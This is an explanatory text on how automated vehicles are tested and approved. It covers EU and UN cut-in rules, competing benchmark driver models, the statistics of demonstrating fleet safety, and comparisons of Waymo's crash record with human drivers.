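A slow car in a car park can be required to avoid every collision, but some collisions on public roads are unavoidable, so regulators have to specify which ones a vehicle must avoid. They do this with scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events that testers can set up, vary and repeat. The cut-in is one of the most closely regulated scenarios. The European Union has a formula for it, while the United Nations has a formula and two mathematical models of a human driver, and the two models often give different results.

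### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead of the shuttle". A logical scenario lists the quantities that can vary and gives a range for each. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, so a tester can run it.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
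|---|---|---|
| Shuttle's speed | 10 to 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Other car's speed | 5 to 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Gap at the cut-in | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Other car's sideways speed | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

Ten values for each of these four quantities make 10,000 concrete scenarios. Adding rain, slope and light, with ten values each, makes 10 million. Engineers therefore keep the list of quantities short, but they then have to make assumptions about everything they leave out.

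De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how such assumptions affect results. Using drone recordings of German motorway traffic, they simulated several driver models in both the recorded traffic and a simplified version with a few parameters, then checked whether each model failed in both. In the UN's version of the cut-in, the other car holds a constant speed, but the simplified runs matched the recordings better when that car could speed up or slow down. In the scenario where a leading vehicle brakes, the UN's simplification missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded braking. A vehicle could therefore pass the simplified test and fail in the traffic it was based on. De Gelder and Op den Camp want the UN to make manufacturers justify their choice of parameters.

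The range of values tested in each scenario matters as much as the list of scenarios. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must support their assumptions with evidence, such as accident data or recordings of real driving. For dangerous scenarios, the ranges should also extend beyond the values in existing databases. This guards against the mistake, described earlier, of concluding from three hours of campus traffic that a leading vehicle never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared.

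### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The EU regulation sorts scenarios into three kinds. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, uncritical encounters, such as a car merging 60 metres ahead of the shuttle. Critical scenarios require an emergency response because something unusual happens or the system reaches its limits. Examples include low sun blinding a camera and other people driving dangerously. In failure scenarios, part of the vehicle breaks. If the shuttle lost its forward radar and could no longer drive safely, it would have to stop in the safest place it could reach, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

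Developers can look for scenarios in recorded data or work them out from expert knowledge. The regulation recommends starting from the ODD and listing each kind of object in it with the things that object might do. Its example list has ten entries for vehicles alone, including stopping, turning and cutting in, and also covers animals, debris and shopping carts. The developers then match each event with suitable responses. An international standard, ISO 34502, organises the search by dividing the driving task into perception, judgement and control. For the cut-in, developers using this division might consider that glare could hide the other car, that its driver could move over without signalling, or that a wet road could weaken the shuttle's brakes.

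### Simulation, track and road

A simulator can run all 10,000 cut-ins without hurting anyone, but its sensors, brakes and other drivers are only models. A test track has real sensors and brakes, with a soft dummy in place of the other car, but a team may manage only a few dozen runs a day. On a public road the traffic is real, but testers can't arrange for a lorry to cut in at 11 metres. Developers therefore usually explore in simulation, check a selection of the results on a track, and use road driving to find what the other tests left out.

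The choice of track runs matters because each test includes so few. Passing 20 difficult cut-in runs shows more about a shuttle than passing 200 easy ones. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used one of the UN's driver models to grade avoidable cut-ins by difficulty, and their test campaign showed that the grading was workable. An authority could use such grades to stop a manufacturer from meeting its quota with easy runs.

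### What "coverage" can mean

Developers often report coverage, the share of possible scenarios that they have tested, but the figure depends on what they count. If the shuttle's developers have listed 50 functional scenarios and tested 48, their coverage is 96%, which does not account for scenarios missing from the list. For the cut-in, they may have run 9,000 of the 10,000 combinations, a coverage of 90%. If the missing 1,000 are all the runs with the shortest gap, the developers have skipped the hardest combinations.

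They could instead weight each scenario by how often it happens. Their tests might then cover 99.9% of the situations the shuttle meets in an hour, because most situations are easy. A regulator should ask for the list, the grid and the frequencies, and above all for a description of the untested situations. Importance sampling, a statistical method, helps with these untested situations. It concentrates simulations where the system is likely to fail, then corrects the results for how rare those situations are on the road.

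Test scenarios can also cover a data set well but miss common types of crash. Olleja's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, describes an attempt to create rear-end crashes from recordings of ordinary driving and near-crashes by replacing the driver with one who never reacts. The resulting crashes were milder than real ones reconstructed by German investigators, and automatic emergency braking prevented a larger share of them. In over half of the real crashes, the vehicle in front was slow or stationary and was not braking. The method couldn't produce such crashes because it used only events in which the vehicle in front braked. An emergency braking system tested only on the artificial crashes would therefore have looked more effective than it was.

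### The EU cut-in rule

Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is above

TTC = v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, β is the automated vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time braking takes to reach β. The cut-in counts as starting once the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. For most vehicles the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds.

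The formula is a stopping distance divided by a speed. Suppose the shuttle is closing at 10 metres per second on a car that has just cut in. The gap shrinks by 1 metre in the 0.1 seconds before the brakes begin to act. While the braking builds up, the shuttle loses about as much ground as if it had not braked for half of that time and had then braked fully, which is another 1.5 metres. Shedding 10 metres per second at full braking takes 10² ÷ 12, or 8.3 metres. The total is 10.8 metres, and at 10 metres per second the shuttle would cover that in 1.08 seconds, which is the limit. (Treating the build-up this way overstates the distance by about 2 centimetres.)

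The limits are much higher if passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts. In that case β is 2.4 metres per second squared and τ is 0.12 seconds.

| Closing speed | Limit, passengers belted | Gap | Limit, passengers standing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s | 2.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | 1.90 s | 15.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s | 60.5 m |

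In the illustrative specification near the beginning, a car cut in 20 metres ahead of the shuttle while travelling 10 metres per second slower, which gives a TTC of 2 seconds. If everyone is belted, the EU rule would require the shuttle to avoid that collision. If people are standing, the minimum TTC at which the rule requires avoidance rises to 2.24 seconds, so the shuttle would no longer be required to avoid it.

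### What the numbers assume

A deceleration of 6 metres per second squared is reasonable on a dry road, but the regulation applies the same limits in all weather. If a slippery road cut the shuttle's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle would need 1.92 seconds to avoid the car in the example, and the limit would still be 1.08 seconds. The shuttle would have to react before the other car was 30 centimetres into its lane, steer round it, or stay off the road in such weather.

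The figure is lower for standing passengers because hard braking can throw them to the floor, but the trade-off looks poor at high closing speeds. Suppose a car cuts in 40 metres ahead of an automated bus that is closing at 60 km/h. If the bus brakes at only 2.4 metres per second squared, it hits the car while still closing at about 36 km/h, which would throw the passengers much harder than firm braking. The rule doesn't require such gentle braking, and a sensible manufacturer would have the bus brake harder, but a bus that hit the car in this way would not have broken the cut-in limit.

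For pedestrians and cyclists, β is 6 even when passengers are standing, so the rule protects people outside the vehicle more than it protects other vehicles. Read literally, the rule is then slightly stricter for a bus with standing passengers than for a car, because τ remains at 0.12 seconds. At 60 km/h, the limit is 1.55 seconds for the bus and 1.64 seconds for the car. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

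A person could not react in 0.1 seconds, but the figure is more realistic for software than it seems, because the rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in. The system therefore has about 0.8 seconds in all to react. Where the automated vehicle turns across traffic that has priority, the regulation sensibly assumes that the approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared.

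The formula also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed. A driver who cuts in and immediately brakes for a queue can make a collision unavoidable even when the TTC is well above the limit.

The automated vehicle still has duties when a cut-in falls below the limit. It may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. Similarly, when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must lower its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, so hitting the pedestrian at 30 km/h instead of 50 would be enough. Slowing down before passing a row of parked vans would be more useful, but that depends on a separate duty to anticipate hazards.

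A manufacturer may depart from these parameters. If the shuttle's brakes take 0.5 seconds to build up, for instance, its limit in the example rises from 1.08 to 1.18 seconds. The manufacturer must document the safety metrics it used instead and the assumptions behind them, and demonstrate that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. It must also support their validity with data from monitoring vehicles in service. A company applying for approval of its first vehicle has no such data, so the authority must initially judge the argument without it.

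### The 2026 tests for self-parking cars

For self-parking cars, the European Commission's amendment of March 2026 replaced the cut-in formula with a duty to avoid all collisions and added a list of tests. In one test, testers put a small object in the car's path at eight places, including behind a bend, at both ends of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop, then continue once the object is gone. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios.

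The object's size is a weak point. The amendment defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A system that couldn't detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger object. The duty to avoid all collisions would still cover the toddler, so an authority should use its power to add tests and choose the size itself.

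### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-type roads while a person in the driver's seat remains available to take over. The original version, approved in 2021, capped the speed at 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

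The regulation's cut-in formula also assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, but its single allowance for delay is 0.35 seconds, compared with 0.25 in the EU rule. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is therefore 1.74 seconds instead of 1.64, so the UN rule is slightly more lenient.

A difference in wording has a larger effect. The UN rule requires the other vehicle's sideways movement to have been visible for 0.72 seconds, whereas the EU rule requires only that the road user was visible. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane must move 1.15 metres sideways to be 30 centimetres over the line. If it moves faster than about 1.6 metres per second, it gets there in under 0.72 seconds and the UN formula doesn't apply. The fastest cut-ins are therefore exempt under the UN rule but not, on a literal reading, under the EU one.

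An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable in three scenarios: a cut-in, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and a cut-out, where the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver could have avoided it. The annex offers two models of this driver and doesn't specify which to use when their results differ. It calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "threshold model" and "fuzzy safety model" describe them better.

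### The threshold model

The threshold model either does nothing or brakes fully. In a cut-in it follows these steps:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notice that the other car is leaving its lane | Its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of the lane |
| Perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Check that the danger is close | TTC below 2 s |
| Start to brake | 0.75 s after perceiving the risk |
| Reach full braking | 0.6 s later, at 7.6 m/s² |

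The first 0.375 metres of sideways movement allow for normal wandering within a lane. After that, at least 1.15 seconds pass before the model brakes. For a cut-out, the model checks whether the obstacle is less than 2 seconds' travel ahead. For sudden braking, timing starts when the leading vehicle's deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared.

The delay is the same however abruptly the other car moves. In the 3.5-metre lane, a car that has just left the wandering zone is still 47.5 centimetres from the line. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres across the line when the model starts to brake, and at 2 metres per second the whole car is already across it.

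### The fuzzy safety model

The fuzzy safety model can also brake gently in anticipation. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

The model first checks whether the two vehicles' paths are likely to meet. It compares the time the other vehicle needs to close the sideways distance with the time its own vehicle needs to get completely past, plus 0.1 seconds. If the sideways time is shorter, it calculates two scores.

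The proactive score is for trouble that has not yet arisen. It uses two stopping distances much like those in RSS, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the assumption that the other vehicle might brake at 7 metres per second squared. The longer distance allows for comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared and a 2-metre margin, and the shorter one needs the maximum of 6. The score is 0 when the gap is longer than the first, 1 when it is shorter than the second, and in between it rises steadily. (The model also subtracts 2 metres from the gap before comparing.)

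The critical score measures whether comfortable braking would still prevent a collision if the other vehicle kept its speed. While the critical score is 0, the model brakes at 4 metres per second squared multiplied by the proactive score. Once the critical score rises above 0, the deceleration increases from 4 to 6 metres per second squared as the score approaches 1. The model brakes after its reaction time, and its deceleration builds up at the same rate as the threshold model's.

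Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 metres per second and a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to cut in from the next lane, 50 metres ahead. The two distances are 59.9 and 41.2 metres. The proactive score is 0.64, the critical score is 0, and the fuzzy model brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared. The threshold model would not brake until the gap was below 20 metres. At 18 metres, the fuzzy model's critical score would be 0.48 and it would brake at about 5 metres per second squared.

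Looking ahead in this way makes the model sensitive to small sideways movements. If the car and the shuttle are 1 metre apart sideways and the car drifts at 0.17 metres per second, it closes that distance in 5.9 seconds. With vehicles 4.5 and 5 metres long, the shuttle needs 5.95 seconds to get past, or 6.05 with the extra tenth of a second, so the check detects a risk. Olleja reports that in ordinary driving without lane changes, cars move sideways at up to 0.17 metres per second 90% of the time. The model may therefore brake for a car that is drifting slightly but not changing lanes.

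### A test on 38 near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They selected 38 near-crashes from recordings of more than 3,000 volunteers in a US study. In each one, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed the cars' movements from video, removed the driver's braking, held the car at the speed it had when the braking began, and let each model take over. The other car repeated its recorded movements.

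| | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 | Earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still fully in its own lane when braking began | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In 63% of the events, the human drivers began to brake while the other car was still fully in its own lane. The threshold model did nothing in four events, and none of those ended in a crash. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The human drivers prevented all 24 crashes, but the model failed to prevent three of them. In all three, the other car moved sideways fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm.

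The fuzzy safety model, by contrast, braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is not careful enough and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

### How far to trust the comparison

The sample is small, and the selection could have affected the results in both directions. The original search found 685 events, and reviewers examined the first 209 with usable data. They then removed cut-ins that looked harmless, those in which the driver steered instead of braking, and those in which distraction contributed. Removing distracted drivers makes the remaining ones look better. So does using only near-crashes, since every driver in the sample had by definition avoided a crash, but only 3 of the 685 events were crashes, which limits this effect.

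Other choices probably made the drivers look worse. The US study found most of its events by searching for hard braking or swerving, so a careful driver who saw the cut-in coming and eased off early would rarely appear. The drivers were also young, with about 66% under 35, compared with 32% of licensed US drivers. Olleja and colleagues believe these drivers were, on balance, average or worse.

If they are right, a careful driver should brake earlier than the people in the sample. That strengthens the case against the threshold model, which braked later than even these ordinary drivers. It weakens the case against the fuzzy safety model, because some of its early braking may match what a careful driver would do, although braking for a car two lanes away is harder to defend.

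The researchers counted the human reaction as starting when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared, and lifting off the accelerator can slow a car by that much. The half-second figure may therefore include the time people took to move a foot to the brake, though this doesn't explain the three crashes.

If a benchmark driver reacts too slowly, a manufacturer can call a crash unpreventable when an ordinary person would have prevented it. A benchmark that is too cautious requires the system to avoid some crashes that no person could, which makes more work for the manufacturer and may lead to unnecessary braking. The first error is worse in an approval test, so the fuzzy model is the better of the two.

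### The Joint Research Centre's case for its model

The fuzzy safety model came from the Joint Research Centre. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared it with RSS and the two models then in the UN regulation. They argue that the other three omit an important part of good driving, because each either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas defensive drivers slow down gently to avoid emergencies. In their results, anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios, and the fuzzy model classified scenarios from real traffic best. The UN proposal to amend the regulation then included the fuzzy model.

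The evidence is weaker because the researchers were testing their own model and, according to Olleja and colleagues, used only everyday driving, which contains few situations that test a driver's limits. In the same data, the model also reacted in many cases where the neighbouring car never crossed the line.

De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran a similar comparison that shows how much depends on the choice. They started each recorded scenario at ten different following distances, ranging from 2 to 0.2 seconds' travel, and counted the collisions.

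| Model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Leader brakes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver based on the UN formula | 349 | 2,202 |
| Threshold model | 538 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 15 |

When the leader braked, the threshold model crashed in 27% of the runs and the fuzzy safety model in 0.3%. A system that crashed in a quarter of these runs might therefore match one of the UN's two models of a careful driver and do far worse than the other. These percentages don't show how often the models would crash in real traffic, because many runs began at distances that no careful driver would choose. The gap between the models may also be exaggerated, because this version of the threshold model responded only to a low TTC, although the UN annex specifies that it reacts to the leader's hard braking.

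### Changes since then

Researchers have since proposed improvements to both models. Neither UN model includes steering, so a crash counts as unpreventable even if a careful driver could have avoided it by moving into an empty lane. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), also at the Joint Research Centre, added an evasive lane change to one of the models, which made the benchmark more demanding, especially at large speed differences.

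Olleja and colleagues suggest detecting a lane change from the other car's sideways speed, with a threshold of 0.15 metres per second, as well as from its position. This would help most with slow drifts. In the example of a car swerving at 2 metres per second, timing from the first sideways movement would save less than 0.2 seconds, and most of the car would still have entered the lane before the threshold model braked. The model also needs to react faster in more urgent situations, as they recommend.

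The regulation has changed little in this respect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of vehicle rules, summarises the regulation's four supplements up to June 2025. The summaries cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and where lane changes are allowed, and none mentions the driver models. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party supported a further change, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but it concerns manufacturers' safety management. A British proposal from May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would reword the basic duty but keep the ban on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so manufacturers and authorities would still have to decide which simulated driver to use when judging whether a collision is preventable.

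## Working out how much evidence is enough

A cut-in test only shows how a vehicle handles cut-ins, whichever simulated driver an authority chooses. It can't show that a fleet will kill fewer than one person in 10 million hours, the 10⁻⁷ figure that the European Commission derived from accident data. The EU regulation makes the manufacturer turn its acceptance criteria into validation targets, but Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't prescribe a method for doing so. The most direct method is to drive until the record is long enough to be convincing.

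### The zero-failure rule

If fatal crashes happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). When T is 3 ÷ λ, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. If an authority requires 3 ÷ λ hours without a fatal crash, a fleet with a true rate of λ or higher will therefore pass no more than 5% of the time. Statisticians describe such a record as showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below λ.

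For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, T is 30 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each run 20 hours a day covers 60,000 hours a day, so it takes 500 days to reach T.

If the authority allows one fatal crash during the test, the test has to be much longer. T must then satisfy e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 4.74 ÷ λ.

| Fatal crashes allowed | Exposure needed | At 10⁻⁷ per hour | Days for 3,000 vehicles |
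|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ λ | 30 million hours | 500 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ λ | 47 million hours | 790 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ λ | 63 million hours | 1,050 |

The authority has to set the number of test hours in advance. Suppose a company plans for 30 million hours without a fatal crash, has one, and asks to continue to 47 million. If the authority agrees, a fleet whose fatal crash rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing with no crash in the first 30 million hours, and a 2.6% chance of passing with one crash in that period and none in the next 17 million. Its total chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and every further extension would raise it again.

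Even a fleet that is twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a fatal crash. To give that fleet an 80% chance of passing, the authority would have to allow up to 12 fatal crashes over about 194 million hours, which would take the 3,000 vehicles nearly nine years to drive. A fleet that is ten times as safe as required has a 74% chance of passing the 500-day test, so large improvements are far easier to demonstrate than small ones.

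### Butler and Finelli, and Kalra and Paddock

Aviation engineers met this problem first. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software, such as an airliner's flight controls, that must fail less often than about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, a single copy would have to run without failure for more than 300,000 years, or a thousand copies running at once for more than 300 years each. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such reliability.

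In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a modest improvement would take billions of miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

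The calculation still holds, but fleets have become much larger. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, rounded the target to 300 million miles when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week. Assuming the service stayed that size and rides averaged about 5 miles, he calculated that Waymo would need roughly 20 years without a death. Waymo (2026) then reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and its total by the end of June was 271.3 million. At that pace, about 17 million miles a month, the fleet would have reached 300 million in August.

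### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures to June 2026 imply roughly these totals:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
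| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from the Waymo counts and treat the human rate as exact. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance adds little error to the human rate, but the intervals leave out any bias in how researchers calculate it. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in the most severe category if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three may be too low. With three more crashes in that category, the reduction would still be about 90%.

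The human rate comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of traffic on ordinary streets. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and it assumes that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this last correction, there would still be a reduction in injury crashes, of about 74%.

Waymo staff developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. In the latest figures, Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. The reduction for rear-end crashes is only 48%, probably because a car can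 do little to avoid being hit from behind, however carefully it drives.

### An independent check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had to report even scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

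This judgement greatly affects the result. The 64 crashes include 39 that the researchers rated "maybe". Without those, Waymo's crash rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes that Waymo reported from driverless operation, Waymo's rate would be 83% higher. That comparison would be unfair, because it would set Waymo's minor scrapes against only the crashes that human drivers thought worth reporting, but it shows that someone could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

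The study's estimates for particular kinds of victim are imprecise. It found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, which puts the rate between 97% lower and 69% higher than that of human drivers. It found three with cyclists, which puts the rate between 62% lower and more than three times as high. Waymo's larger data set, which counts injuries of any severity, has 7 pedestrian crashes where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 cyclist crashes where they would have had 65.

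The two studies also use very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains the whole difference in Phoenix, where the rates are 1.95 and 1.33, but only a small part of the difference in San Francisco. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer for San Francisco, but even against the lower benchmark, its injury crash rate of 0.67 there would be 47% below that of human drivers.

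The IIHS study found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers in all police-reportable crashes was smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%) or Los Angeles (71%). Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. In the study's data, San Francisco's human drivers had about half as many police-reported crashes per mile as Phoenix's but almost the same rate of injury crashes, so the police there probably record fewer minor ones. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was 76%.

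### Criticisms and replies

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect using federal crash reports from all operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the vehicle had people in it. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer for the overall result. Teoh and colleagues add that fewer people at risk may be a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis put more traffic on the road.

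A harder problem is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Human readers might be less influenced by the wording, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of text.

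Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can answer the objection about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

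All these results concern one company, Waymo. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that driverless cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in the same city. Most other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer "on a limited scale".

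### Deaths

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result. The IIHS data allow a rough check. Human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on the roads in that study. (This is about twice Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none a third of the time.

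Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet that had driven that far could claim with 95% confidence to be safer than the average driver only if it had been in at most one. Waymo's mileage is therefore close to enough for this comparison. It is further from enough for the European criterion, for which the zero-failure rule requires 30 million hours. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours.

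### Ways to need fewer kilometres

Few companies will ever have Waymo's mileage, and none has it before launch. Several methods reduce the amount of driving needed, but each assumes something that the extra driving would have shown.

The simplest approach is to count events more common than deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are frequent enough for 6.1 million miles to reveal moderate to large differences. This approach assumes that the rate of minor collisions rises and falls with the rate of serious ones. In Waymo's case the two were only loosely related, since the reduction was larger for more severe collisions. Minor collisions therefore understated the safety benefit, but they would overstate the safety of a system that avoided scrapes and occasionally failed to see a lorry.

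**Conservative Bayesian inference** gives credit for what an assessor already knows. Suppose that after studying the design and the earlier tests, the assessor is 90% sure that the fatal crash rate is no more than a tenth of the limit λ. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this belief. If the fleet is good, its rate is exactly a tenth of λ, and if it is bad, its rate is only just above λ, where it is hardest to detect. After T hours without a fatal crash, the odds that the fleet meets the limit are

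(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(0.9λT)

The assessor is 95% sure when these odds reach 19 to 1, at T = 0.83 ÷ λ. The 3,000 vehicles would need 138 days instead of 500. But if the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, T rises to 3.27 ÷ λ, slightly more than the zero-failure rule requires. The saving therefore comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief. An authority should ask what evidence supports the 90%, and shouldn't accept the figure from the company's own engineers.

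**Importance sampling**, mentioned in the previous section, requires fewer simulations because it concentrates on the dangerous cases. Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the shuttle crashes in 1% of the dangerous ones and none of the others. It crashes once in a million cut-ins, so engineers who simulated ordinary traffic would need 100 million cut-ins to see 100 crashes. If they simulate only dangerous cut-ins, they need 10,000, and they divide the resulting crash rate by 10,000. This assumes that they know how common dangerous cut-ins are and that the others are harmless. If one cut-in in 2,000 is actually dangerous, the shuttle crashes five times as often as they estimate.

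A related approach uses the results of each batch of simulations to choose the next. Mobility Engineering's *Sharper Testing Delivers Better AV Performance* describes Project Certus, a British project whose software looks for the scenarios where the system's behaviour is most uncertain. It reached a "confidence rating" of 77% with 550 scenarios, compared with 56% for 2,500 scenarios spread broadly. The technical sales lead of the company that heads the project wrote the article, which doesn't explain how the rating is calculated. The rating is a different measure from the 95% confidence of the zero-failure rule, and it doesn't give a crash rate. The method looks useful for finding faults, but finding them doesn't prove that they are rare.

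**Re-simulation** provides more evidence from miles that a fleet has already driven. Engineers replay a recording with new software in control, or calculate what would have happened if a test driver hadn't taken over. In its 2020 paper, Waymo counted simulated collisions alongside real ones. In one simulated collision, another vehicle cut in and immediately braked, and the Waymo car rear-ended it. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the drivers' place. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

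Re-simulation assumes the simulated people behave as real ones would. If the new software brakes the car a second earlier than the old software did, the car behind in the recording won't react and may hit it. Engineers can program the car behind to react, but the result then depends partly on their model of its driver. Re-simulating reconstructed crashes also can't reveal the mistakes that only software makes, because those crashes came from human mistakes.

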